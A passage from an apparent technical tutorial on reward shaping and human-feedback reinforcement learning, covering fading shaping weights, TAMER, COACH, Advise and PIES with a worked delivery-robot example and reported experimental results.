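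Lower scores are better in this task. On a 25 × 25 grid, shaping improved the score from −10.53 to −13.34 with an existing neural network and from −15.70 to −17.40 with Yang's own. On a 10 × 10 grid, it improved the existing network's score from −10.50 to −13.01. In a second task, the agent placed larger blocks to keep the wiring short. Adding the potential to an algorithm called GRPO made the wiring slightly longer, at 751,804 instead of 748,241. The shortest wiring, 693,999, came from using the potential to adjust the probabilities of actions instead of the reward.

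These comparisons are between scheduled shaping and no shaping, so they don't isolate the effect of the fade. The formula also has a flaw that makes the fade more important than Yang suggests. Without discounting and with a fixed weight β, the shaping rewards add up to β[Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)]. Yang treats this sum as harmless because it depends only on the two endpoints, but the agent chooses the final layout. Unless the program sets the final layout's potential to zero, the agent earns extra for finishing with a high-potential layout. Lowering the weight reduces this bias, but some of it remains because the weight has a floor. Part of the improvement may come from the bias itself, if such layouts also tend to do well in the simulator.

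### Letting performance set the weight

A designer who fixes the schedule in advance has to predict how fast the agent will learn. Huang and colleagues tested an alternative on language models that carried out household, shopping and science tasks in text simulations. A smaller model, already trained on the task, guided each larger model by pulling the larger model's word choices towards its own. This guidance is an extra term in the training objective rather than a shaping reward, but it raises the same question of when to stop using it.

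They first measured how much a short period of guidance helped students at different levels. The benefit shrank as the student caught up with the teacher, and became negative once the student was better. They therefore set the weight to

w = max(1 − student's success rate/teacher's success rate, 0)

using an average of the student's last five measurements. If the teacher succeeds 60% of the time, a student at 15% gets a weight of 0.75 and a student at 45% gets 0.25. When the student reaches 60%, the program removes the teacher permanently.

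| Weight on guidance | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Set by performance | 69.7% |
| Linear, 20 updates | 68.3% |
| Linear, 40 updates | 59.6% |
| Linear, 60 updates | 63.3% |
| Linear, 80 updates | 63.5% |
| Cosine, 80 updates | 62.2% |
| Step, 80 updates | 57.2% |

The best fixed schedule came close, but finding it took several training runs. Huang and colleagues evaluated one final version of each model three times, so these figures don't measure how much results vary between training runs. The uneven results for the linear schedules suggest that this variation could be large.

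Never removing the guidance was clearly worse. On a wider set of five tests, with the same pair of model sizes, students averaged 53.0% without a teacher, 39.1% with constant guidance and 64.8% with the performance-based weight. The method's main drawback is the computing time needed to train the teacher. Huang and colleagues included that time in a separate comparison with a larger teacher, and the students still did better than those trained without one. On the shopping task, for the same total computing time, they reached 77.1% in training, against 64.0% without a teacher.

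A designer could use the same idea in reverse to fade in a carpet penalty. For example, w could rise with the robot's delivery rate and reach 1 when that rate is 80%. With c = 0.2, the long route would become better once the robot delivered on 32.4% of its trips. But if the robot then struggled with the long route, its delivery rate would fall, the penalty would shrink and the robot would go back to the carpet. The designer could prevent this cycle by letting w rise but never fall.

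Other methods learn the weights. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu et al., 2020) frames this as two nested problems, known as bi-level optimisation. The inner level trains the policy on R + z(s, a)F(s, a), where the weight z can differ for every state and action. The outer level adjusts z to increase the task return, by estimating how a small change in z would change the policy and how that would affect the return.

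According to Bahrpeyma, the experiments showed that the method could exploit useful shaping rewards, ignore harmful ones and turn some unhelpful ones into useful ones. This makes it attractive when the designer doesn't trust the shaping reward. However, it adds a second layer of optimisation, with gradients that take a lot of computation to compute or approximate. Where the outer level compares the results of different training runs, random variation between them can also distort the comparison.

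The method has no proof of policy invariance, even if F is potential-based. Suppose z is 1 when the robot steps onto the carpet and 0 on every other move. The robot then receives the penalty of 0.405 and no later shaping reward offsets it, so the short route is worth 0.324. The outer level should eventually detect the loss in task return, but no theorem guarantees that it will correct the weight.

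Bi-level optimisation is also a poor choice for a lasting preference if the outer level measures only the task reward. Avoiding the carpet lowers the task return from 0.729 to 0.590, so the outer level will tend to reduce the weight of a carpet penalty that works. To prevent this, the designer has to include carpet crossings in the outer objective and must therefore still decide how much they matter.

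In Reward Training Wheels, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a second learning program as a teacher that raises or lowers the weights of the auxiliary rewards as the student's ability changes. Bahrpeyma reports that the method improved on hand-designed rewards in simulated navigation and in off-road driving with a physical vehicle. The designer doesn't have to write a schedule but must train another learner, and the method has no invariance proof either. Devidze's teacher is an expert with more freedom, which redesigns the reward itself to suit the learner's current policy.

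No performance-driven method in Bahrpeyma's survey provably preserves the optimal policies exactly, but he notes that nothing in the theory rules it out. A method can respond to performance and still preserve the optimal policies if it multiplies a valid potential-based term by a single weight and adjusts that weight only between episodes. The weight can then take any value, based on measured performance, without changing which policy is best within an episode.

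### Letting uncertainty set the weight

A shaping reward can also change because the agent becomes more certain of the information behind it. Ma and colleagues (2025) base theirs on success rates, as Bahrpeyma describes. The program draws each success rate at random from a Beta distribution instead of using its best estimate directly. This distribution covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and narrows as evidence accumulates.

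Suppose the delivery robot keeps such a record for a doorway and starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. Its first draw could fall anywhere between 0 and 1. After 8 successful trips and 2 failures, the draws average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.12. After 80 successes and 20 failures, they average 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The shaping reward therefore varies widely at first, which encourages the robot to try different places, and becomes steadier as the robot makes more trips, without a preset schedule.

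In a continuous environment the robot rarely visits exactly the same state twice, so Ma and colleagues estimate the counts from similar states, using an approximation that keeps the computation manageable when the state has many dimensions. Experiments suggest that the method is stable, but it has no invariance theorem. A bonus for being in promising states can also let the robot earn reward by circling beside the goal. If those episodes run out of time and count as failures, the recorded success rate will fall and weaken the incentive, but the robot may waste many episodes before that happens. Using the success rate as a potential, and applying the pairing rule when it changes, would remove the incentive to circle.

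Marom and Rosman (2018) offer a stronger guarantee. Their method starts with the designer's beliefs about the rewards and gives them less influence as the agent gathers experience. In a simple version, a belief that counts as much as 10 observations has a weight of 10/(10 + n) after n real ones, so the weight falls to a half after 10 observations and a tenth after 90. Bahrpeyma reports that under suitable conditions for Q-learning, the resulting policy agrees with the optimal policy of the original task. A badly wrong belief can still slow the agent down for a long time. If the designer expresses a dislike of carpet as a belief that carpet cells give low rewards, that belief will eventually lose its influence as the robot gathers experience.

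## Human feedback used as a reward

A designer who can't write a formula for careful driving may still recognise it. A person can supply the reward by watching a robot and pressing one key to approve of what it just did and another to disapprove. Researchers call these signals *evaluative feedback*. A program turns each press into a number, usually 1 or −1, assigns it to one or more of the robot's recent actions, and trains the robot on the result.

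*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) describes adding a user's rewards to the task reward as arguably the most common form of reward shaping. It also lists systems that use human feedback as the only reward. In those systems the trainer's signals replace R, so the theorems on policy invariance don't apply.

### How TAMER learns from a trainer

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which learns from a human trainer's signals and uses no task reward. In a board game, the task reward comes only at the end, so the agent has to work out which moves earned it. A trainer who knows the game can foresee the consequences of a bad move and object almost at once. TAMER therefore treats each signal as a judgement of an action that already takes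 its long-term effects into account. Predicting these judgements is a supervised learning problem, which means fitting a model to labelled examples.

The program first has to allow for the trainer's reaction time. It assumes a probability distribution over delays and divides the signal among recent actions according to the probability that the trainer was reacting to each one. In one task, Knox and Stone assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. Suppose each of the delivery robot's steps takes 0.3 seconds. The robot steps onto the carpet, then back onto bare floor, and a signal of −1 arrives just as it finishes stepping back. The step onto the carpet happened between 0.6 and 0.3 seconds earlier, which covers three quarters of the possible delays, so it gets 75% of the signal. The step back gets the other 25%, although it was what the trainer wanted.

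Next, the program updates its model of the trainer, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the signal for taking action a in state s. Suppose the model stores a separate number for each state-action pair, all starting at zero. Its prediction for the two moves is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 0, so the error is −1. With a step size of 0.2, the number for stepping onto the carpet changes by 0.2 × (−1) × 0.75 = −0.15, and the number for stepping back changes by −0.05. Later approval for stepping back can correct its undeserved −0.05. When no signal arrives, the program changes nothing, because the trainer may have looked away or stopped training.

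The robot then takes the action with the highest predicted signal. The next time it reaches the edge of the carpet, its other moves still have predictions of 0, so it tries one of those. Disapproval also makes the robot explore, though it may never discover a good action that the trainer doesn't know about. The model can be wrong about the size of the signals as long as it ranks the actions in each state as the trainer would.

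Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Tetris with nine trainers and on Mountain Car with 19. The Tetris agents cleared an average of 66 lines in their third game, while a competing method took about 120 games to reach 50. Other methods learned nothing in their first 100 games but eventually cleared thousands or even hundreds of thousands of lines. In Mountain Car, the TAMER agents did better than Sarsa, a standard algorithm, for about five episodes, until a well-tuned version of Sarsa caught up. The trainers gave their agents a fast start, but the trainers' judgement limited how good the agents could become. Most Tetris trainers stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve their agents further.

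### Deep TAMER

The original TAMER used a simple linear model, which works poorly on raw images. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with a neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. Before any human training, part of the network learned from images of random play to compress two screen images from 51,200 numbers to 100. Only a small network on top of this part then had to learn from the trainer's feedback.

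For each recent action, the program reduces the error

w[Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

where h is the signal and w is the probability that the trainer was reacting to that action. The original TAMER compares the signal with one weighted prediction for all the recent actions together. Deep TAMER compares it with each action's prediction separately, so it pulls them all towards the same number, some more strongly than others. It also stores every signal and keeps retraining on the stored ones. The trainers gave a signal about once every 25 time steps, and the program retrained every 10.

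Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes. The agents' average score passed the trainers' average after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's average by the end. Six of the nine agents played better than their trainers, which is possible because a person can recognise a good throw without being able to make one reliably. Five other people used the original TAMER, and their agents learned nothing useful. Two standard deep learning algorithms of the time also failed in 15 minutes. With days of training, such algorithms scored between 35 and 70 out of 270.

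Bowling suits this method because a throw takes few decisions and the task reward comes only after the ball has rolled. The 15 minutes also don't include the trainers' 10 minutes of practice or the time spent learning to compress images.

### Combining a trainer's model with the task reward

A task reward is correct by definition but often comes late. A trainer can give feedback sooner, though some of it will be mistaken. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight ways of using both. They took two finished models of trainers' feedback on Mountain Car, one typical and one the best of 19, and used each model, Ĥ, to help Sarsa learn the task over 500 episodes. The table compares each method's total task reward with that of Sarsa alone. In the methods that reduce Ĥ's influence over time, it shrinks by 2% after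 every episode.

| Use of Ĥ | Fades | Total task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Added to Q only when choosing an action | Yes | Best |
| TAMER chooses the action with probability p | Yes | Second best |
| Added to the task reward | Yes | Better than Sarsa |
| Added to Q for choosing and for learning | No | Better than Sarsa |
| Starting values for Q | No | Not consistently better |
| Potential, Φ(s) = max Ĥ(s, a) | No | Little effect |
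| Extra action, "do what TAMER would do" | No | Better with the best model, much worse with the typical one |
| Extra input to the Q estimates | No | Worse than Sarsa |

These results are for Q estimates that started low, at about −120. The methods mostly did worse when the estimates started at 0, which was too high for this task. The estimate for each action fell when the agent tried it, so the actions the trainer favoured soon looked worse than the ones the agent had never tried.

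The potential probably failed because trainers judge actions rather than states. If a trainer approves of the right move in every state, the highest predicted signal is about 1 everywhere, and a potential that is the same everywhere gives the agent no guidance. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) had reported a similar result with TAMER, where the agent learned almost nothing when its model of the trainer's signal depended on the state alone.

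The ranking comes from one task, and Knox and Stone reported each method's results using the best of four to six settings. With the better of the two trainers' models, only the top two methods earned more total reward than a TAMER agent that used the model alone.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011) let the trainer teach while Sarsa was learning. Their program raises the weight on Ĥ in states similar to those where the trainer has recently given feedback, then lets it decay. A schedule fixed in advance would be unsuitable because the trainer can step in at any time. Two of the researchers acted as trainers, each time for ten episodes starting at episode 0, 20 or 60.

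Adding Ĥ to Q when choosing actions helped at all three starting points. Adding Ĥ to the task reward helped at first, but performance collapsed within 50 episodes of the trainer stopping and took about 100 more to recover. This method had worked in 2010, when the model was complete before Sarsa started and had the same weight in every state. It isn't clear which difference mattered, but Knox and colleagues suspect the problem is how Sarsa handles future rewards. When Ĥ is part of the reward, Sarsa adds up all the approval it expects later in the episode, rather than counting just the approval for the next action, as it does when Ĥ only affects the choice of action.

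### What trainers actually do

All these methods make assumptions about what a key press means. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal tested such assumptions by asking 18 people to teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.75. The trainers could use the mouse to send any reward from −1 to 1 and attach a reward to a particular object by clicking on it.

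All but one of the trainers succeeded, though they didn't use the signals as the algorithm assumed. On average, 69.8% of their signals were positive, and most trainers already favoured positive signals in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was doing badly. Some believed she would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that trainers may have given up on negative signals because Sophie didn't visibly react to them.

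Many trainers also tried to reward actions that Sophie had not yet taken. Fifteen of the 18 gave positive signals to the empty bowl or baking tray while it was still on the shelf. No step of the recipe calls for an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, so these signals can only have meant "use this next". The algorithm ignored which object the trainer had clicked and treated the signal as a reward for Sophie's last action. If she had just put the flour in the wrong place, the trainer's hint about the bowl rewarded that mistake.

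The trainers changed their approach as they learned how Sophie worked. Many stopped clicking on objects once they noticed that it made no difference. They also gave more signals per action as training went on, apparently because they saw that feedback was helping. Users of Cobot, a program that learned social behaviour in an online text world, gave less feedback over time, so designers can't rely on either trend.

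Trainers may also raise their standards, as Skinner's dog trainer does on purpose. Knox, Fasel and Stone suggest that people reward improvement more than absolute quality, so the same action may earn approval on the first day and nothing on the third. They didn't test this directly, but it is one reason TAMER keeps updating its model and gives more influence to recent signals. Their example of feedback about the future is an owner who shouts "No!" at a dog staring at a cupcake. The owner doesn't mind the staring, but a program that applies feedback only to past actions would learn that staring is bad.

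### Why approval can stop an agent from finishing

Frequent approval causes trouble when an agent gives a lot of weight to the future. Suppose a trainer gives the delivery robot 1 for each step towards the goal and −0.5 for each step back. When the robot is one move from the goal, finishing earns 1 and ends the episode. Stepping back and forth for ever instead earns

−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²)

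With γ = 0.9 this is 2.11, so the best policy is never to deliver the parcel. With γ = 0.7 it is 0.39, and the robot delivers it. The best policy changes at γ = 0.82. The trainer has created a positive cycle even though they disapproved of every wrong move.

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) noticed that most earlier systems had used unusually low discount factors for human feedback, and TAMER in effect uses γ = 0. They suspected the reason was positive cycles, in which an agent can keep collecting net positive reward by repeating the same behavior, because trainers consistently give more approval than disapproval. In data from two earlier TAMER experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had done so, including eight whose Tetris agents could hardly clear a line.

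To test this, they trained Mountain Car agents on the models of 19 earlier trainers, with discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. With γ = 1, all 19 agents ended up with the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. As performance fell, the agents collected more predicted approval, so they were learning the behavior that was rewarded. But the trainers had given their signals to agents with γ = 0, and might have behaved differently with agents that had other discount factors.

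In a second experiment, 42 people recruited online trained agents live, and each agent used a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The agent had to find its way through a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. The program recomputed the agent's plan about 40 times per move, so the agent was always close to the best policy for its current model of the trainer. Any failure was therefore likely to come from the rewards rather than from slow learning.

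Success fell steadily as the discount factor γ rose. At the end of training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained a positive cycle. Some trainers had tried to adapt. With γ = 0, all trainers gave more approval than disapproval, while with γ = 0.99 or 1, most gave more disapproval. Even so, half of the mostly disapproving trainers still left a positive cycle in their reward models.

A trainer could avoid the problem by giving only disapproval, so that the agent receives less of it the sooner it reaches the goal. But, as with other penalties, the agent may instead end the episode with a nearby accident.

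### Making the task continue after the goal

Another remedy is to keep counting rewards after the agent reaches the goal. Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment with 107 trainers and returned the agent to the start each time it reached the goal, without ending the episode, so reaching the goal no longer stopped the approval. In the delivery example with γ = 0.9, a robot that keeps making deliveries receives 1 on every move, for a discounted total of 10, compared with 2.11 for pacing back and forth. In the experiment, success was about equally high at every discount factor below 1.

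Agents that gave more weight to future reward also seemed to learn where the goal was, not just which moves the trainer liked. Knox and Stone started agents that had learned the task from each of ten cells off the best route. With γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached the goal from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 found another way. Only one agent with γ = 0.9 and one with γ = 1 managed this, and none with a discount factor below 0.9 did. Part of the difference in the first test may be due to the agents having visited different cells during training.

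The remedy worked less well when Knox and Stone tested agents that couldn't plan over the whole grid and mostly updated their estimates for nearby cells. Half of these agents needed at least 250 moves to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for agents that updated every cell. The trainers' approval is again the likely reason. It raises the value of cells near the agent, while distant cells stay at their starting value of zero, so the agent keeps returning to places it already knows. Large tasks force most agents to mostly update nearby estimates, so Knox and Stone recommended low discount factors for practical use and left agents that look further ahead to research.

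### Whose preference the agent learns

A trainer can give the delivery robot a preference without working out the size of a penalty. Under TAMER, the trainer only has to disapprove whenever the robot heads for the carpet, and the preference lasts as long as the robot follows its learned model of the trainer's feedback. But the robot learns which moves the trainer liked without learning the reasons, so if a box blocks the long route, the trainer's past signals may not show it what to do instead.

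The preference is less likely to last when the robot also learns from the task reward. Suppose the trainer's model predicts 1 for the first step of the long route and −1 for the first step of the short one, and the program adds wĤ to Q when choosing an action. Once the robot has learned the true returns, it takes the long route only while 2w is greater than 0.139. If w starts at 1 and shrinks by 2% per episode, the robot goes back to the carpet after about 130 episodes. Knox and Stone wanted the trainer's influence to fade because they regarded the task reward as the final measure of performance. A designer who wants the preference to last can keep w above 0.07.

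Adding a fixed multiple of Ĥ to Q, both when choosing actions and when learning, doesn't preserve the preference either. By the same reasoning as in Wiewiora's proof, this only changes the starting values for an agent with a table of Q-values, and experience then corrects them.

The trainer's preference may also differ from the designer's. In the Tetris and Mountain Car experiments, Knox and Stone told the trainers what counted as good performance and scored the agents on that measure. The results therefore measure how well people can pass on someone else's goal. A user at home gets no such instructions. According to Knox, Fasel and Stone, trainers usually have in mind a range of behaviour that is good enough, which may widen when they get bored or narrow when the agent does better than they expected. A robot trained by a bored user may learn that it can occasionally cross the carpet, even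 if neither the user nor the designer would have agreed to that at the start.

The designer also affects what the robot learns, because the same approval from the trainer can teach it to deliver the parcel or to pace in front of the goal, depending on the discount factor the designer chooses.

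## Human feedback used as a judgement of behaviour or as advice

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) argue that people use approval to mean roughly "that was good", not as a reward for the agent to add up and maximise. A robot that treats approval as a reward can end up pacing in front of the goal to collect more of it. How good an action looks to a trainer depends on what the agent usually does, so the same action can earn praise early in training and disapproval later.

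### Praise that depends on current skill

They tested this on people recruited online, who trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell quickly without walking on green cells. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog cut across the green cells, an alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dog behaved as described for two episodes, but in the third every dog took the alright route, and participants rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50.

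Everyone saw the same first step in that third episode. Its average rating was 9.8 after two bad episodes, −18.3 after two alright ones and −10.8 after two good ones. People praised the step if it improved on the earlier episodes and criticised it otherwise.

An action's advantage changes sign in the same way. Suppose the delivery robot's trainer has a dislike of carpet equivalent to a penalty of 0.2 per cell, so the short route is worth 0.387 to the trainer. The six-move route over bare floor is worth 0.590, and an eight-move route, also over bare floor, is worth 0.478. The table shows the advantage of setting out on each route when the robot almost always takes the route in the left-hand column.

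| Robot's usual route | Carpet route | Eight-move route | Six-move route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 0 | +0.091 | +0.203 |
| Eight moves | −0.091 | 0 | +0.112 |
| Six moves | −0.203 | −0.112 | 0 |

A trainer who signals the advantage praises the eight-move route while the robot is still crossing the carpet, and criticises it once the robot has learned the six-move route. Praise for the six-move route fades to zero as the robot adopts it, so the trainer can stop without telling the robot that training is over.

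The dog ratings fit this model only partly. If people's ratings exactly matched the advantage, the step should have scored about zero after two alright episodes, not −18.3. Participants may have compared the dog's actions with the best route as well as with its past behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the agent's current policy, but weaker evidence that it equals the advantage.

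A program that treats feedback as fixed ratings, as TAMER does, can unlearn correct behaviour when a trainer's praise fades. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it drove forward. Suppose the rapid rewards had added up to 5 for staying and 3 for moving forward. A single reward of 1 would pull the estimate for staying down towards 1, and once that estimate fell below 3, the robot would move forward.

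### COACH: feedback in place of the advantage

Many reinforcement learning programs have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) replaces the critic with a person. After each action it changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a)

Here f is the trainer's signal, α is the learning rate, π(s, a) is the probability of the action, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which changing θ makes the action more likely. Approval moves θ in that direction and disapproval moves it the opposite way. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for common actions getting more updates than rare ones.

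Suppose α is 0.5 and the robot chooses between two routes with a softmax policy, taking the carpet route 80% of the time. One signal of −1 lowers the preference score for the carpet route by 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1 and raises the other score by the same amount. The robot then takes the carpet route about 77% of the time. The method stores no rating that a later, weaker signal could overwrite, so any approval makes the approved action more likely.

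If the trainer's feedback f equals the advantage, the average update follows the gradient of the expected return, and MacGlashan and colleagues show that the policy converges to a local optimum. The trainer can't see the policy and has to estimate it by watching the robot.

The TurtleBot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, too fast for a person to judge actions one by one. The program therefore credited each signal to the action taken six steps earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before it. The weight halved about every 0.45 seconds for signals of 1 or −1, but about every four minutes for a special signal of 4, so one press could reinforce a long sequence.

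The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in less than two minutes. For one of them, the trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave a feedback signal of 4. The robot then went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at this one and at one that required alternating between the two objects. The comparison is only a demonstration, because the trainer was one of the researchers and knew what kind of feedback COACH needed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended the method to deep neural networks.

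Some trainers may signal something other than the advantage. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) examined COACH with three kinds of feedback: the advantage, an ordinary reward for each step, and a label of 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one. They found that COACH can learn the wrong policy because it ignores the discount factor. For example, if a trainer gives the delivery robot only a reward of 1 for each delivery, the short and long routes both total 1 without discounting, so the feedback doesn't lead COACH to favour the short one.

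Their version, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ, and they proved that it converges with all three kinds of feedback. However, their proof for correct/wrong labels assumes that the labels never stop. E-COACH adds up the labels as if they were rewards, so if the episode ends at the goal, the robot can again earn more by stepping back and forth than by finishing.

### Advise: feedback as a noisy label

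Another way to avoid adding up approval is to use it as evidence about which action is right. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, built a method called Advise on this idea. It assumes that the trainer knows the right action and that each "right" or "wrong" label is correct with probability C. If an action has Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is optimal is

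C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

With C = 0.8, three "right" labels and one "wrong" label give Δ = 2 and a probability of 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 94%. With C = 0.55, the same labels give only 60%.

This formula allows several actions to be optimal. Griffith and colleagues mostly assume that the trainer has only one in mind, so that a label for one action is also evidence about the others. The probability of action a is then proportional to

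C^Δₐ (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for the other actions)

Suppose C = 0.8 and the robot has Δ = 2 for the long route and −1 for the short one. The two scores are 0.8² × 0.2⁻¹ = 3.2 and 0.8⁻¹ × 0.2² = 0.05, so the long route has a probability of 98.5%.

The program multiplies these probabilities by the ones the robot has estimated from the task reward, then rescales the products to add up to 1. If the robot is 95% sure from experience that the short route is best, the labels still make it take the long route 77% of the time. If it is 99.9% sure, it takes the short route 94% of the time. Advise is therefore risky for a lasting preference, because it relies on the trainer's preferred action also being the one that earns the most task reward. If those actions differ, the robot returns to the carpet once it has enough experience and the trainer has stopped adding labels.

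Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with methods that turn labels into numbers, on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program in place of the teacher. The table gives each method's gain over the same learner without a teacher, in total reward over 300 episodes, as a fraction of the maximum possible. The first number is for Pac-Man and the second for Frogger. The paper's table swaps the settings of the two middle cases, so the rows here follow the paper's discussion of the results.

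| Teacher | Added to the reward | Added to Q when choosing | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every move, always correct | 0.54, 0.11 | 0.58, 0.16 | 0.77, 0.45 |
| Labels every move, 55% correct | −0.47, 0.00 | −0.33, 0.05 | −0.01, 0.02 |
| Labels 10% of moves, always correct | 0.14, 0.03 | 0.16, 0.04 | 0.21, 0.16 |
| Labels half the moves, 80% correct | 0.17, 0.05 | 0.25, 0.09 | 0.13, 0.22 |

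The main benefit of Advise is that a poor teacher did almost no harm. But Griffith and colleagues gave it the true value of C, while they tuned the other methods for a perfect teacher. When they set C to 55% for a teacher who was right 80% of the time, most of Advise's gain disappeared. Overestimating C helped slightly in these games, though they warn that it can lead to a worse policy when labels are rare. When they used the labels as rewards in Frogger, they had to keep the value very low, because a larger one could trap the agent in endless loops, whereas in Pac-Man the ghost forced the agent out of such loops.

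In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had ten volunteers guide agents in Pac-Man. The agents learned better from the volunteers than from a program that followed an optimal policy, because the program marked as wrong every move that differed from its own, including moves that would also have won. Advise has the same weakness because it assumes a single right action.

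With the volunteers, feedback worked better when it influenced the choice of action than when it changed rewards or value estimates. The reverse was true in simulations where about half the feedback was wrong, because bad advice about an action has an immediate effect. Feedback early in training was much more useful than the same kind of feedback later.

### The attempt to make any advice safe

A designer may have advice in the form of a formula, such as "give 1 for every move right or down", and want to use potential-based shaping because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Converting the formula into a potential is awkward. If the designer gives a recommended action a potential of 1 and everything else 0, then without discounting, taking that action brings a shaping reward of 0 − 1 = −1, which discourages it.

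Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed letting the program find the potential. While the agent learns its task, a second value function Φ learns from the advice with its sign reversed. The program uses the changing Φ as a potential that depends on both state and action:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a)

Once Φ has converged, it equals the discounted Φ of the next step minus the advice, so F equals the advice on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues also claimed that the method shifts each Q-value by the initial potential Φ₀(s, a), so that starting Φ at zero would leave the optimal policy unchanged.

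The experiments looked convincing. On a 20 × 20 grid, adding the advice directly to the reward trapped the agent in a cycle of positive rewards, while the new method sped up learning. In a task where a cart balances a pole for up to 10,000 steps, the new method averaged 9,982 steps at the end of training, compared with 9,511 for advice added directly and 5,115 without advice. Each figure is for that method's best discount factor.

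But the two claims can't both be true. If F equals the advice on average, the agent is in effect training on the task reward plus the advice, which is the unsafe method that the potential was supposed to replace.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error in the proof (*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, 2020). The shaping rewards from time t onwards telescope to −Φₜ(s, a), where Φₜ is the potential at the time of the action. The original proof used Φ₀ instead, which is correct only for the first action. Devlin and Kudenko's theorem on changing potentials still holds because their Φₜ(s) depends only on the state, so it shifts the values of all the actions in a state equally. A potential that also depends on the action can change how the actions rank.

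Suppose the advice gives the delivery robot 0.2 for setting out on the long route. Φ for that action settles at −0.2, so a shaping reward of 0.2 raises the action's value from 0.590 to 0.790. The short route has a value of 0.729, so the robot takes the long one. To recover the original ranking, the program must add the current Φ back when it compares actions, which gives 0.790 − 0.2 = 0.590 for the long route.

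Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a 2 × 2 grid with advice that rewarded moving away from the goal. With the original method, the agent never settled on the shortest path, even with more exploration. This problem did not appear in the 2015 experiments because they used only good advice. With the correction, the agent found the shortest path despite the bad advice.

But the correction also defeated the purpose of the method, because on the 2 × 2 grid the corrected agent learned more slowly with good advice than an agent with no advice. Good advice keeps lowering Φ for the recommended actions. The program shapes the reward with an earlier Φ and then adds back the latest, lower Φ. This subtracts more than the shaping added, which discourages those actions.

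### PIES: advice that fades

Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward and Φ from the reversed advice, and picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Subtracting Φ favours the recommended actions. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on the agent relies on Q alone, so bad advice can delay it but can't change what it finally learns. The method resembles Knox and Stone's most successful way of using a trainer's model, which also affected only the choice of action and faded over time, but Φ includes advice the agent expects to receive later in the episode.

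PIES reached the best policy on the 2 × 2 grid whether the advice was good or bad. With good advice, it also learned faster than an agent without advice on the 20 × 20 grid and in the pole-balancing task. However, Behboudian and colleagues chose the length of the fade to suit the advice. On the 2 × 2 grid, the best length was 50 episodes for good advice and 5 for bad. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't choose the length this way. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises the fixed schedule because it can waste training on bad advice and stop using good advice too soon.

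Like any other guidance that fades out, PIES isn't suitable for a lasting preference.

### Marking bad behaviour to repair a reward

Advise and PIES both assume that the task reward is right. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, start from a reward that is wrong and use feedback to correct it. Their method, ITERS, works in rounds:

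1. The agent trains for 10,000 or 20,000 steps, and the program shows the user the ten episodes that score best under the current reward.
2. The user marks any stretch of bad behaviour and explains the objection by pointing to a feature of the state, to the actions, or to a rule such as "more than five orders in a week".
3. The program makes 10,000 variations of each marked stretch, keeping what the user objected to and randomising the rest.
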